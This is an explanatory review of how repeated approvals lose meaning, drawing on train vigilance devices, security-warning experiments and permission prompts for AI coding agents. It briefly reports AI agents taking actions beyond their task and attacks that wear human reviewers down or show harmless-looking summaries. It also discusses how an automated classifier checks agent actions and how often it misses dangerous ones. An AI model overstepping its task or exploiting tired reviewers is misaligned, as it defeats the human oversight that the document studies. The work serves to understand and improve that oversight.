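# Habituation and rubber-stamping when people must keep renewing authorization

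## What a renewed authorization is meant to prove

A renewed authorization is a permission that lasts only as long as a person keeps confirming it. Railways use it so that a train does not keep running if its driver can no longer operate it. Software companies use it with AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by running commands and changing files, so that an agent does not act without its user's consent. The confirmation is usually a small action, such as pressing a pedal or clicking "approve". People who do this hundreds of times may come to do it by reflex, and a reflexive confirmation looks the same in the log as a deliberate one.

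In the late 1990s, a freight driver in New South Wales had to press a button at least once every 60 seconds. If nobody in the cab pressed it, a light flashed, then a bell rang, and if the crew still did nothing, the brakes came on automatically. *The effectiveness of driver vigilance control systems on locomotives* (Haworth, Regan and Larsson, 2000) reviewed this equipment, called a vigilance device, after two freight trains collided.

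Programmers working with Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, have faced a comparable routine. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes a default setup in which a permission prompt (a request to allow one action) appeared before the agent ran a command or modified a file, and the programmer approved or refused. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August 14, 2026, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans start in a mode where an automated classifier does the checking. Programmers can still switch back to approving by hand.

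### Prompt, answer and silence

The train driver and the programmer go through the same sequence. It begins with a renewal prompt, a request that a person must answer for a machine, process or permission to continue. A timer triggers the driver's prompt, and the programmer's appears when the agent attempts something that needs approval. Once the person answers, the train or agent carries on, and the sequence repeats at the next interval or command. If no answer comes, the system stops or loses its permission, which is called a fail-closed default.

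Designers sometimes extend the rule to equipment failures. EKE-Electronics' *VCS*, a manufacturer's product page, describes a vigilance system that also brakes the train if the device loses power. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar safeguard. After the classifier has blocked three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent stops and a human takes over the decision. If the program is running without an interface for reaching a human, the process terminates. An authorization lease, which is a permission that expires at a set time or limit unless someone renews it, applies the same logic over a longer period. One example is a contractor's building pass that lapses every quarter.

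The programmer can answer yes or no, but the driver can only press, because the driver's prompt concerns no particular action. In both cases, the fail-closed default penalizes hesitation. A driver who does not press triggers an emergency stop, and a programmer who does not click ends up with an idle agent and a late project. The rule guards well against an operator who has collapsed or walked away, but it gives everyone else a constant reason to answer quickly.

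### Presence, attention and judgement

An answer to a renewal prompt may serve as evidence that someone is present, that she is attentive, or that she has judged this particular request acceptable. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

Presence is the easiest thing to establish, but early equipment did even that badly. The traditional deadman's handle on a locomotive had to stay pressed down, and Peter, Fuchs and colleagues (1983) pointed out in *The SIFA Train Function Safety Circuit* that a dead body or any sufficiently heavy object could hold it down. Its German successor, the SIFA, required the driver to release a pedal or lever at least once every 35 seconds. The researchers accepted that this verified physical presence and a readiness for simple movements, but doubted that it verified anything about the driver's mind.

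Their reason was that a proper test of sustained attention uses sparse, unpredictable and barely perceptible signals, so that a person whose mind has wandered will miss some. The SIFA's lamp and horn were unmistakable and came at a fixed point in every cycle. Fruhstorfer, Langanke and colleagues (1977), in *Neurophysiological Vigilance Indicators and Operational Analysis of a Train Vigilance Monitoring Device*, had already reported that drivers settle into a spontaneous rhythm with the device, which lets them work it correctly even when their vigilance is low. When Peter and colleagues recorded the brain activity of people in a dark, silent chamber, sample recordings showed them drifting into light sleep, rousing briefly to work the pedal in time, and drifting off again. The recordings establish that this can happen, but they don't show how often it happens in a cab, because the subjects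 had nothing to drive. A prompt that arrives on schedule, whatever the state of the line ahead, and always has the same correct answer does not test attention.

Judging a request takes relevant information as well as attention. The filesystem study *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, an ordinary command that a programmer might read closely and see no reason to reject. Approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains, but the prompt does not show that code. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the more general point that the information needed to judge an agent's action may lie outside that action. For instance, copying a file to a shared folder is harmless unless an earlier step filled that file with customer records. The reviewer must also be able to recognise a problem and be free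 to act on it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends giving oversight to people who have the expertise to evaluate an agent's output and who do not benefit from its approval.

Rubber-stamping is a failure of judgement. It means approving something without an examination that could have led to refusal, and even a wide-awake person can do it. A driver who presses a vigilance button is not, strictly speaking, rubber-stamping, because the driver has not been asked to examine anything. But the driver can still press it without paying attention to the railway, which the device was supposed to prevent.

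### How an answer loses its meaning

Someone who moves into a house beside a railway line looks up at the first few trains but eventually stops. This is habituation, in which the response to a repeated stimulus weakens for reasons other than tiredness or dulled senses. Both exclusions are part of the scientific definition, which Rankin and colleagues updated in 2009 and which the review *Habituation to pain* quotes. Experimenters can check for them. In *Olfactory Jump Reflex Habituation in Drosophila and Effects of Classical Conditioning Mutations*, fruit flies jumped less and less in response to a repeated odour, but violent shaking restored the jump at once, too quickly for exhausted muscles to have recovered. The response also faded more slowly when the odour was stronger or the gaps between presentations were longer. A fly's jump reflex is very different from a programmer reading a command,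 but the finding suggests that the spacing of renewal prompts is worth testing in people.

An automatic response is a practised action, such as pressing a button, that a person performs without considering the prompt's content. Similarly, someone might lock the front door and later be unable to remember whether they did. In interviews with Peter and colleagues, train drivers said that they operated the SIFA "instinctively" after a couple of days, and that it was "second nature" after some months.

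The same thing can happen to a check that two people perform aloud. In *Involuntary automaticity*, Toft and Gooderham describe a radiotherapy patient whose treatment beam should have passed through a wedge that weakens it. Nobody had entered the wedge into the computer. On 14 of 15 treatments, the console displayed "OUT" instead of "IN", and each time a pair of radiographers missed the error during their verbal double-check. Twelve radiographers took part, in varying pairs, and the patient received 2.5 times the prescribed total dose. Toft and Gooderham attribute such failures to a state in which staff believe they are concentrating but give the items only superficial attention. Records can't confirm what the radiographers were thinking, but it is hard to blame one careless employee for an error that so many colleagues repeated.

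Habituation and automatic response often occur together, though they have opposite effects on visible behaviour. Habituation makes a response fade, whereas an automatic response continues, and may even become smoother, as the person stops thinking about it. A fail-closed default pushes people toward both, because the machine stops if they don't press, but nothing happens immediately if they stop looking at the prompt.

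Other answers lose their meaning because the person has chosen not to review what they are approving. For example, people often tick "I have read the terms and conditions" without opening them because they have decided that reading is not worth the time. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described skipping review when they were under time pressure. Some users switch permission prompts off altogether and accept the risk because, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of them in a session. Choosing not to look may be foolish or sensible, depending on the stakes. Unlike someone who approves by reflex, a person who makes this choice could explain it, and might choose differently with fewer prompts or a later deadline.

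When someone fakes the signal, as with the weight on the deadman's handle, it no longer shows even that they are present. In 2024 the bank Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen employees over what a regulatory filing described as simulated keyboard activity that gave an impression of active work. Pringle (2024), in *Wells Fargo has fired a bunch of employees*, reported that the filing did not say how they had done it, but that devices for the purpose are easy to buy, including "mouse jigglers" that keep a cursor moving and clickers that press random keys.

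Tiredness is a different problem from all of these, although the software industry's usual phrase, "approval fatigue", makes them easy to confuse. Anthropic uses the phrase for people who stop paying close attention to what they are approving, which can happen even when they are well rested. A tired operator responds worse to everything, and rest helps. Habituation may affect only the response to the familiar prompt, and rest does not make the prompt less familiar. If a driver is so tired that they miss the prompt altogether, a fail-closed default handles this properly by stopping the train. The German recordings show a worse situation, in which a practised rhythm let drowsy people pass a test that their drowsiness should have made them fail.

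Habitual approval differs from trusting a machine too much. Someone with excessive trust may study a request closely and still approve it because the agent is usually right, while someone clicking from habit may have no opinion of the agent at all. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work by Google DeepMind that treats the two as separate targets for an attacker. One kind of attack would wear reviewers down until they approve without scrutiny. Another would exploit their readiness to believe the machine by showing them harmless-looking summaries. The distinction also matters for permission systems that learn from a user's past approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, and software that treats it as growing trust would then mistakenly give the agent more freedom.

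### Measuring whether people refuse what they should

Three rates describe how well a person sorts requests. The base rate is the share of all requests that should be refused. The catch rate is the share of those bad requests that the person refuses. The false refusal rate is the share of acceptable requests that the person refuses.

Suppose 1,000 requests arrive and 10 of them are bad. A careful reviewer refuses 8 of the 10 bad requests and 50 of the 990 harmless ones. Her catch rate is 80%, her false refusal rate is about 5%, and she approves 942 requests, or 94%. A colleague who refuses 58 requests at random also approves 94%, but on average stops fewer than one bad request. A third reviewer who approves everything is still right 99% of the time. Approval rates and overall accuracy are therefore very poor measures of how well a reviewer catches bad requests when those requests are rare.

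The catch rate isn't enough on its own either, because a reviewer can reach 100% by refusing everything. Anthropic's classifier, an automated reviewer, shows the tradeoff. A fast first filter let through 6.6% of a set of dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Anthropic reports that adding a slower second check reduced the share of ordinary actions blocked to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions let through to 17%.

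To calculate a catch rate, someone has to know which requests were bad. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but that could reflect excellent review of mostly harmless commands or no review at all. To measure a catch rate, the company replaced one prompt in each of 1,053 paid testers' sessions with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 148 actions that overstepped the agent's task went ahead under one design, 133 of them with the user's personal approval. Those numbers show who let the actions through, but they don't give a miss rate, because the 148 exclude the actions that users refused.

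In an experiment, the correct answers can be known because the experimenter plants the bad requests. But the setting is somewhat artificial. Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and the code was not their own. Usage records cover an enormous amount of real work and can show approvals getting faster or more frequent over time, but they seldom show whether each approval was correct. Judging this afterwards is slow and selective. Anthropic found only 52 examples for its test set of real dangerous actions, drawn from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the set could not include actions that nobody noticed.

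Researchers who ride in cabs and cockpits can see where people look and whether they carry out a check, which is better evidence about attention than any log. But they too need to know the correct response before they can score a judgement. Accident investigators know it with hindsight. The crew in the New South Wales collision passed signals at danger and kept acknowledging the vigilance device until the crash was inevitable, and Haworth and colleagues concluded that a crew could operate the device largely automatically, without conscious attention. One such case refutes the idea that an acknowledgement guarantees attention, but it doesn't show how often people acknowledge without attending, because investigators do not open inquiries into journeys on which the driver noticed the signal and stopped.

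Institutional records, such as files of permissions that officials renewed by signature, are like usage records in that they don't show whether the approvals were right unless an audit re-examines some of the cases. Researchers can calculate how much an approval should reassure anyone from the catch rate (the share of bad requests refused) and the false refusal rate (the share of good requests refused), but they have to measure those rates by observation. Trials of improved prompts have to report both, because a warning alarming enough to make people refuse every request would catch every bad one but make the system unusable.

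## Theory: why repeated approval carries less and less information

A programmer may give her five-hundredth permission prompt far less thought than her first, and psychologists and economists explain this in several ways. Her attention to the prompt may have faded. She may still read it but want stronger evidence of danger before she refuses, because nearly every earlier request was harmless. She may have stopped believing that a prompt signals danger, or decided that checking isn't worth the effort. The right explanation matters because a remedy that works for one cause can fail for another.

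### Habituation to the prompt

Thompson and Spencer listed nine characteristics of habituation in 1966, which a Florida State University course handout, *Characteristics of Habituation*, summarizes. *Habituation revisited* (Rankin and colleagues, 2009) refined the wording and added a tenth, long-term habituation, in which some effects last for hours, days or weeks. Much of the evidence for the list comes from simple reflexes, such as leg movements in cats with severed spinal cords and the startle response in rats. Applying the list to people who read requests is an extrapolation, but it yields testable predictions.

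In habituation, a response weakens with repetition, usually fast at first and then more slowly until it levels off. People who face repeated renewal prompts will probably look at and read them less while continuing to click. If attention follows this curve, a reviewer loses most of it over the early prompts, so a company that cuts her daily load from 200 prompts to 100 may gain less than it hopes.

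When the prompts stop for a while, the response recovers at least partly, so a reviewer should be more alert to the first prompt on Monday than to the last one on Friday. But after several rounds of repetition and rest, the response fades faster or further than it did originally. The effects of exposure also keep accumulating after the response has reached its lowest level, so a reviewer who has stopped reading and then clicks through another hundred prompts should take longer to recover than one who takes a break immediately.

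Habituation also spreads to similar stimuli. If the same grey box appears when an agent wants to read a file and when it wants to delete a database, the programmer may be as inattentive to the deletion as she has become to the file reads. A box that looks quite different should get a fuller response. Responses to strong stimuli fade more slowly, as the fruit flies showed. This favours conspicuous prompts, although few people would tolerate such an intrusive prompt each time an agent opened a file. Dishabituation, the recovery that violent shaking produced in the flies, gets weaker each time the shaking is repeated.

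Researchers agree on these regularities much more than on their cause. Groves and Thompson (1970), in *Habituation*, proposed that behaviour reflects two independent processes, one that weakens the response and another, sensitization, that strengthens it. Sokolov's older theory holds that the brain compares each stimulus with a stored model of earlier ones and responds to a mismatch. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, drew on both ideas to predict that polymorphic warnings, which change their appearance between showings, would hold attention longer than fixed ones, and tested this with brain imaging and other methods.

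*A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* (Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues, 2019) simulates a more exact model by the psychologist Allan Wagner. The model represents a stimulus in memory as a large set of elements. Each element is inactive, fully active, or in a refractory state from which the stimulus cannot reactivate it. In the standard simulation, a stimulus makes 80% of the inactive elements fully active. At each later time step, a tenth of the active elements become refractory, but only a fiftieth of the refractory ones become inactive again. If the stimulus returns 32 steps later, many elements are still refractory, and the peak response is about half its original size. The steps don't correspond to seconds, so designers can't use the model to decide how far apart to place prompts.

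Wagner attributed longer-lasting habituation to a learned association between the stimulus and its surroundings. Sitting down at the same desk, for example, makes part of the stimulus's representation refractory (temporarily unresponsive) before the stimulus appears. Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2021) point out in *Context-Specific Habituation* that, in this account, wider spacing should slow the decline within a session but strengthen the habituation that carries over to later sessions, because each stimulus has longer to form the association. People who renew an authorization lease once a day could therefore stop paying attention to it slowly but lastingly.

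There is little evidence for this in people. In one experiment that Dissegna and colleagues review, participants learned to ignore a distractor that appeared suddenly over a background picture, such as a country landscape. The next day, it distracted them again if the background had changed to an industrial scene, but not if the background was the same. In another experiment, which measured skin conductance, changing the screen's background or the room's furniture made no difference.

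### Rare problems and a rising threshold

Even a reviewer who reads every prompt has to decide how suspicious a request must look before she refuses it. Signal detection theory describes that decision. Each request gives her an impression somewhere between innocent and alarming. Bad requests look more alarming on average, but some harmless ones look worse than some bad ones, so any threshold she chooses will produce mistakes. Her sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average impressions of bad and harmless requests, in standard deviations. Raising her threshold lowers both her false refusal rate and her catch rate. To improve one without worsening the other, she needs a higher d′.

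*Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* gives a formula for the threshold that makes the largest possible share of answers correct. It assumes that both kinds of impression follow bell curves of equal width. If b is the base rate and zero is the midpoint between the two averages, then

threshold = ln((1 − b) / b) / d′

When half of all requests are bad, the threshold is zero. As bad requests become rarer, it climbs. For a reviewer with a d′ of 2, the formula gives these results:

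| Base rate | Best threshold for accuracy | Catch rate | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 1 in 10 | 1.10 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 2.30 | 9.7% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.45 | 0.7% | 0.0004% |

When only 1 in 1,000 requests is bad, a reviewer who makes the fewest possible errors approves more than 99% of the bad ones, even though she can tell good requests from bad as well as before.

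Accuracy is a poor goal when one kind of mistake is far more harmful than the other. If approving a bad request is 999 times as harmful as refusing a harmless one, the reviewer's best threshold at that base rate goes back to zero. She then catches 84% of the bad requests but refuses about 190 harmless ones for every bad one she stops. Better evidence would let her catch most bad requests with far fewer needless refusals. If a redesigned prompt doubled her d′ to 4, perhaps by showing what a script contains, she would catch 61% of the bad requests and refuse only about one harmless request in 10,000, even if she cared only about accuracy.

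People miss more targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* recounts a study in which Wolfe and colleagues had people screen simulated baggage. When the share of trials containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose four-fold. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the same effect. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe it as mainly a change in threshold, with little change in sensitivity. Some of the effect may also arise because people get used to pressing "absent" and press it before they have finished looking.

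Older experiments on sustained attention used signals that soon disappeared. A screening image, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, stays in view until the examiner moves on. A permission prompt does too, although judging a command is a different task from searching an image. Real screening also has very low base rates, with three or four cancers for every 1,000 women screened in North America.

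How far the threshold moves depends on what people learn about their answers. Caruso and colleagues describe several experiments in which people became more reluctant to report a rare target only if they received feedback. With feedback, people learn from a long run of confirmed "nothing there" answers to expect nothing. Without it, the shift can reverse. Levari and colleagues found that when one category became rare in a sorting task, people started to include borderline cases in it. A programmer sees at once that an approved command ran and nothing broke, but she may not find out about a leaked password for months. If she treats each approval without a visible problem as proof that she was right, her threshold should rise further than complete feedback would justify.

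Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, offer a rival explanation. The 60 participants in their analysis looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T present on either 10% or 50% of trials. After a quarter of the trials, they reported whether they had been thinking about the task. Accuracy was lower when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. Participants received no feedback, and threshold shifts tend to be weak without it, so the two explanations may hold in different settings.

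### False alarms and the decision not to check

A reviewer can also stop taking prompts seriously because experience has taught her that they rarely signal a real problem. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz's 1984 book *Cry Wolf* examined how warnings lose credibility when the threatened event doesn't happen. A permission prompt interrupts her in case something is wrong, and when nothing is, it works like a false alarm. Habituation is a separate effect, because repetition should reduce her attention even if most prompts concern real dangers and so keep their credibility. The two explanations are closer under a theory by Hall and Rodriguez, which Dissegna and colleagues describe, in which people habituate to a stimulus because nothing of consequence follows it.

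In a 1995 laboratory study, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton measured how people respond to unreliable alarms, using alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten participants responded roughly as often as the alarms were true, a pattern called probability matching. Most of the rest responded to every alarm or to none. If a programmer followed probability matching when 1 request in 1,000 was bad, she would examine 1 request in 1,000. She would choose it without knowing which requests were bad, so she would catch only 0.1% of the bad ones, even if she never misjudged a request she examined. However, the alarms in the study were true at least 250 times as often as that, so the pattern may not hold at such a low rate.

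Unlike matching, which is usually a poor strategy, ignoring a warning can be a good one. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that computer users who reject security advice are often making a sensible economic choice. Following advice is worthwhile only if the effort is less than the reduction in risk multiplied by the harm. Herley imagines an attack that hits 1% of users a year and takes ten hours of each victim's time. Even advice that prevented every such attack would take more time than it saved if each user spent more than 0.98 seconds a day following it.

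The same calculation applies to a renewal prompt. Suppose a careful check takes 30 seconds of a programmer's time, worth $0.50, and catches 80% of problems, which occur once in 1,000 requests. Each check then prevents 0.001 × 0.8 = 0.0008 problems on average, so it is worth doing only if a problem costs more than $0.50 ÷ 0.0008, or $625. If the programmer also wrongly refuses 3% of harmless requests, and each refusal wastes $5, the break-even cost of a problem rises to about $812.

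A quick glance may be a better choice than a careful check. Ignoring false refusals, a glance that costs $0.05 and catches 10% of problems breaks even when a problem costs $500. A careful check costs $0.45 more and catches another 70% of problems, so the extra expense is worthwhile only if a problem costs more than about $643. If a typical problem costs $550, a programmer who weighs these costs and benefits correctly will glance at each prompt and let 90% of the bad requests through.

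These calculations assume that whoever does the checking also bears the loss. Suppose a problem costs $2,000, and the programmer bears 10% of that while her employer or its customers bear the rest. A careful check prevents $1.60 of expected loss for $0.50 of effort, so it is worthwhile overall. But it saves the programmer only $0.16, so if the effort is hers, she is better off clicking through. Herley found a similar split in online banking, where banks absorbed almost all the losses from fraud while customers made the effort to avoid it. This split helps explain why people ignore prompts, though ignoring them can still be a bad decision for those who bear the loss.

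The programmer also needs to know the base rate, which other people's behaviour can change. Herley found no evidence that a browser's certificate warning, which appears when a site cannot properly prove its identity, had ever saved a user from harm. But he also observed that attackers avoided certificates so that they wouldn't trigger the warning. The warnings may have been false alarms because they deterred attackers. If attackers learned that everyone approved everything, they would have less reason to avoid triggering prompts, and ignoring prompts could become risky even if it was sensible a year earlier.

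### What an approval is worth as evidence

An auditor looking at the log wants to know how likely it is that an approved request was harmful. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the answer. Call the base rate b, the catch rate c and the false refusal rate f. Out of all requests, a share b(1 − c) are harmful and get through, and a share (1 − b)(1 − f) are harmless and get through. The chance that an approved request is harmful is therefore

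b(1 − c) / [b(1 − c) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

Suppose two reviewers each see the same million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and each refuses 3% of the harmless ones. A careful reviewer who catches 90% of the harmful requests approves 100 of them among 969,130 approvals, or about 1 in 9,700. A careless reviewer who catches 10% approves 900 among 969,930, or about 1 in 1,080. Harmful requests are nine times as common among the careless reviewer's approvals, even though both reviewers approve about 97% of all requests. The risk before review was 1 in 1,000, so the careless reviewer's approval hardly changes it.

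The two approval rates are 96.91% and 96.99%. Even if an auditor knew that both reviewers had exactly the same false refusal rate, reliably telling them apart by their approval rates would take roughly 700,000 requests per reviewer. In practice the auditor would not know this, and a difference of 0.1 percentage points in how often the reviewers refuse harmless requests would outweigh the gap. In general, going from catching every bad request to catching none can raise the approval rate by no more than the base rate of bad requests, here 0.1 percentage points. An approval rate alone therefore cannot reveal rubber-stamping when bad requests are rare.

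An approval multiplies the odds that a request is harmful by (1 − c) / (1 − f). This ratio is about 0.10 for the careful reviewer, so her approval cuts the odds to roughly a tenth of what they were. For the careless reviewer it is 0.93, so the odds barely change. If the catch rate falls to the false refusal rate, the reviewer refuses good and bad requests equally often, so the ratio is 1 and approval carries no information.

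Renewing the same permission several times does not necessarily fix this. Two careful checks would cut the odds to about a hundredth if the reviewers made their mistakes independently. But someone who overlooks a problem in January because the form does not show it will probably overlook it again in April. Many repeated confirmations can add little information, as happened with the radiotherapy staff who kept missing the same error on their console.

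### Remedies on which the theories disagree

Changing a prompt's colour, layout or animation should help if the problem is habituation, because the new version no longer matches what the reviewer has learned to ignore. It should do little for someone who has decided that checking is not worth $0.50, because a red background doesn't change the cost of the check or the size of the loss. If false alarms have destroyed the prompt's credibility, the reviewer may read a redesigned version carefully a few times, but will mostly find harmless requests again.

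Making approvers share the loss from a bad approval gives a calculating reviewer a reason to check, and should make one who refuses too rarely more willing to refuse. But it may not change how a habituated reviewer behaves, because habituation happens without awareness and she may honestly believe she is reading each prompt. A rest from prompts could help her, but it would not change the calculating reviewer's incentives.

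The obvious remedy for a threshold that has drifted too high is to plant bad requests among the real ones. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets, including pairing up searchers and forcing them to answer more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one worked: inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback into long stretches without feedback. False alarms also rose. A calculating reviewer might also respond to planted requests if approving one had consequences for her. Habituation theory gives less reason to expect planted requests to help, because they would look just like the ones she has stopped reading.

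Removing harmless prompts has the broadest support of any remedy. It reduces repetition and false alarms, and raises the base rate of bad requests. If an automatic filter handled enough harmless requests that 1 in 50 of the rest was bad, the same $0.50 check would pay for itself once a problem cost more than about $31, instead of $625. But the filter would have to pass the bad requests on to the reviewer, because she can't refuse requests she doesn't see.

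An experimenter could try to separate the explanations by changing how the prompt looks for half the participants and comparing catch rates. If the change didn't improve the catch rate, that would count against habituation as the main cause. An improvement would be harder to interpret, because a reasoning reviewer might take the unfamiliar prompt as a sign that the request was unusual and worth the 30 seconds. To rule that out, the experimenter would have to tell participants beforehand that the changes were random.

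## Laboratory and simulator experiments on repeated warnings

Researchers at Brigham Young University in Utah have run a series of experiments on security warnings that changed their appearance between showings, measuring attention first and decisions later. In an early study, Anderson, Vance and colleagues showed repeated warnings to 25 people during a single session in a functional MRI scanner, which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (2017), by Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, reports that activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and kept falling after that. Anderson's team also compared 12 ways of varying a warning. The four that held attention best were adding a symbol such as an exclamation mark, turning the background red, and making the warning jiggle or zoom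 as it appeared.

### Five days in a scanner

A single session can't show whether attention recovers overnight, so Vance and colleagues scanned people at the same time each day for five days. They also tracked the participants' eye movements. They recruited 16 people aged 19 to 29, but a scanner fault reduced the sample to 15. Each day the participants saw 260 images for three seconds each. Twenty warnings appeared four times in identical form, and another 20 appeared four times with a different variation each time. The remaining images showed ordinary software, and 20 of them were new each day. These new images allowed the researchers to separate habituation from tiredness, because a tired participant would respond less to them too.

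People's eyes rested on each warning an average of 9.1 times on the first day and 7.35 times on the fifth, a drop of 19%. More than half of that drop had happened by day two. Within a day, these fixations fell by about 0.25 with each repetition, or roughly 0.76 between the first showing and the fourth. Overnight, they rose by 0.37 on average, about half of the day's decline, which is the partial recovery that habituation theory predicts. The brain scans also showed partial recovery on days two to four, but no significant recovery on day five.

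Polymorphic warnings slowed the decline in attention but did not stop it. Within a day, each repetition reduced fixations by about 0.31 for an unchanging warning and about 0.20 for a polymorphic one. When the researchers counted repetitions across the whole week, the gap narrowed to 0.115 against 0.091. Attention to polymorphic warnings recovered no better overnight than attention to unchanging ones, possibly because participants saw all four versions of each warning every day, so none was new after the first session. The animated versions also drew fewer fixations initially, since people couldn't fix their eyes on a warning while it was moving.

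The study had only fifteen participants, but the group had calculated from a pilot study that four would be enough to detect the basic effect of repetition. That calculation doesn't cover the much smaller differences between polymorphic and ordinary warnings, so the evidence that polymorphic warnings reduce habituation is weaker than the evidence that habituation occurs.

The experiment also can't show that anyone made a worse decision. Participants rated how severe each warning was, which kept them engaged, but they had nothing to approve or refuse. The wording of each warning also stayed the same between showings, so people who recognised one had little reason to study it again. Some of the fall in brain activity may therefore reflect efficiency, as when a driver reads a familiar road sign correctly at a glance. This efficiency becomes dangerous when a familiar-looking warning says something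 new. To test for that, the researchers would have had to change the text of a few warnings and count how many people noticed. They later measured refusals in a three-week experiment with an app store.

Vance, Kirwan and colleagues conclude that the root cause of habituation is an obligatory brain response, not wilful carelessness. The scans support the idea that attention fades without anyone deciding to ignore a warning. But the experiment gave people no reason to look closely, such as a reward for spotting a change, so it can't show how much of the inattention in an ordinary office is a choice. Herley's computer users, who reject security advice because it takes more time than it saves, could have brains that habituate in the same way.

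### From harmless notifications to security warnings

Habituation theory predicts that inattention to harmless dialog boxes will carry over to a dangerous one that looks similar. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 600 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants had ten seconds to decide whether a picture of Batman was animated or photographic, and they believed that each mistake cost them five cents of a 50-cent bonus. After each picture, they had to click "continue" to dismiss a box that reported their score.

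At one point a different message replaced the score box. Half the participants saw it after their first picture, and the other half after their fifteenth, when they had already dismissed 14 score boxes. Most people saw an imitation of a Firefox browser message. A request for the user's location and a request to install a browser extension looked much like the score box. Messages about saving a program and about opening a spreadsheet with macros, which are small programs inside the file, looked quite different. The researchers counted how many people clicked through, and the percentages below are calculated from the odds they reported.

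| Message | Clicked through after picture 1 | Clicked through after picture 15 | Odds ratio (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location request | 25% | 46% | 2.60 (1.20–5.62) |
| Extension request | 25% | 39% | 1.95 (0.89–4.24) |
| Save a program | 3% | 3% | 1.00 (0.14–7.34) |
| Open a file with macros | 13% | 8% | 0.59 (0.18–1.92) |

Dismissing 14 harmless boxes within a few minutes nearly doubled the share of people who granted the location request. People who saw a security message late also moved the mouse across it about 37% faster, which the researchers take as a sign that they were paying less attention. To check for tiredness, the researchers showed a fifth group a picture of a yellow duck instead of a security message. This group reacted to the duck about as quickly after 15 pictures as after one, so a general change in speed can't easily explain the results.

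The evidence that similarity caused the difference is weaker. With about 60 people in each group, the confidence intervals are wide, and the data on saving a program are consistent with anything from a large fall in the odds to a sevenfold rise. The four messages also differed in content. Sharing a location may seem less risky than saving an unknown program, and people may relax more readily about small risks as they get used to a task. The reaction times don't clearly separate the messages either. The researchers treat the decline for the program-saving message as no different from zero, although their table lists a p-value of 0.021, below the usual threshold for significance. They also acknowledge that people may have responded faster because they had learned the task or become absorbed in it.

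A stronger test would show the same request to some people in a familiar box and to others in an unfamiliar one. Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2025) later combined two field experiments with another brain-imaging study. They found that habituation spread less from ordinary notifications to a warning when the warning looked different or required a different response. This is a reason for coding agents to use a distinct prompt for dangerous actions.

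### Answering a prompt while half asleep

Researchers who study security warnings look for a response that fades, but train drivers must keep responding to a vigilance device even as their attention fades. Peter and colleagues studied the German version of this device, the SIFA, in a silent chamber, comparing people's use of its pedal with electroencephalogram (EEG) recordings of their brains' electrical activity. The subjects kept their eyes closed, and if they held the pedal down too long, an 85-decibel horn sounded two and a half seconds before a real train would have braked.

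One subject, though drowsy or lightly asleep for long stretches, released the pedal at intervals well below 20 seconds and never received a warning. The horn sometimes woke subjects briefly, but they often woke spontaneously, shortly before releasing the pedal. The SIFA therefore tested for alertness at the moment in each cycle when the operator was most likely to be awake.

People in the chamber did not drive, but in earlier experiments the same researchers had people drive a car at night on monotonous roads while operating a simulated SIFA. Their EEGs and blinking showed lapses in alertness, and their driving got markedly worse, but even people with no training kept operating the device satisfactorily.

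Practice seems to make the problem worse. A later laboratory study compared 12 train drivers who knew the SIFA well with 12 truck drivers who did not. Nine train drivers and four truck drivers fell into light sleep at least once. Yet the train drivers set off fewer horn warnings relative to how often they slept, and only truck drivers made errors that would have stopped a train. The train drivers had apparently learned to wake themselves in time.

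Lapses may come from the effort of paying attention as well as from mindless pressing. Grier (2003) had people press a button for each ordinary event and withhold the press when they spotted a critical one, much as a reviewer clicks through harmless requests and stops at a bad one. The task was meant to encourage mindlessness, but detection declined over time in both this task and a comparison task, and people found the two equally demanding and stressful. Grier concludes that sustained attention fails because it takes effort. If that is also true of reviewing requests, a programmer may miss a bad command late in the day because she has been trying hard for hours, and shortening her queue would help more than giving the requests a red background.

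### A search for habituation that found none

The US Federal Railroad Administration paid for a direct test of habituation in people who answer renewal prompts as part of their job. In *Evaluation of Habituation to Alerts in Locomotive Cabs*, Ozdemir, Pirooz and colleagues (2024) put nine locomotive engineers (train drivers) in a simulator for up to six hours each. They treated the first session as a trial run and analysed the other eight. They reported no evidence of habituation after reviewing more than 43 hours of video and the simulator's logs.

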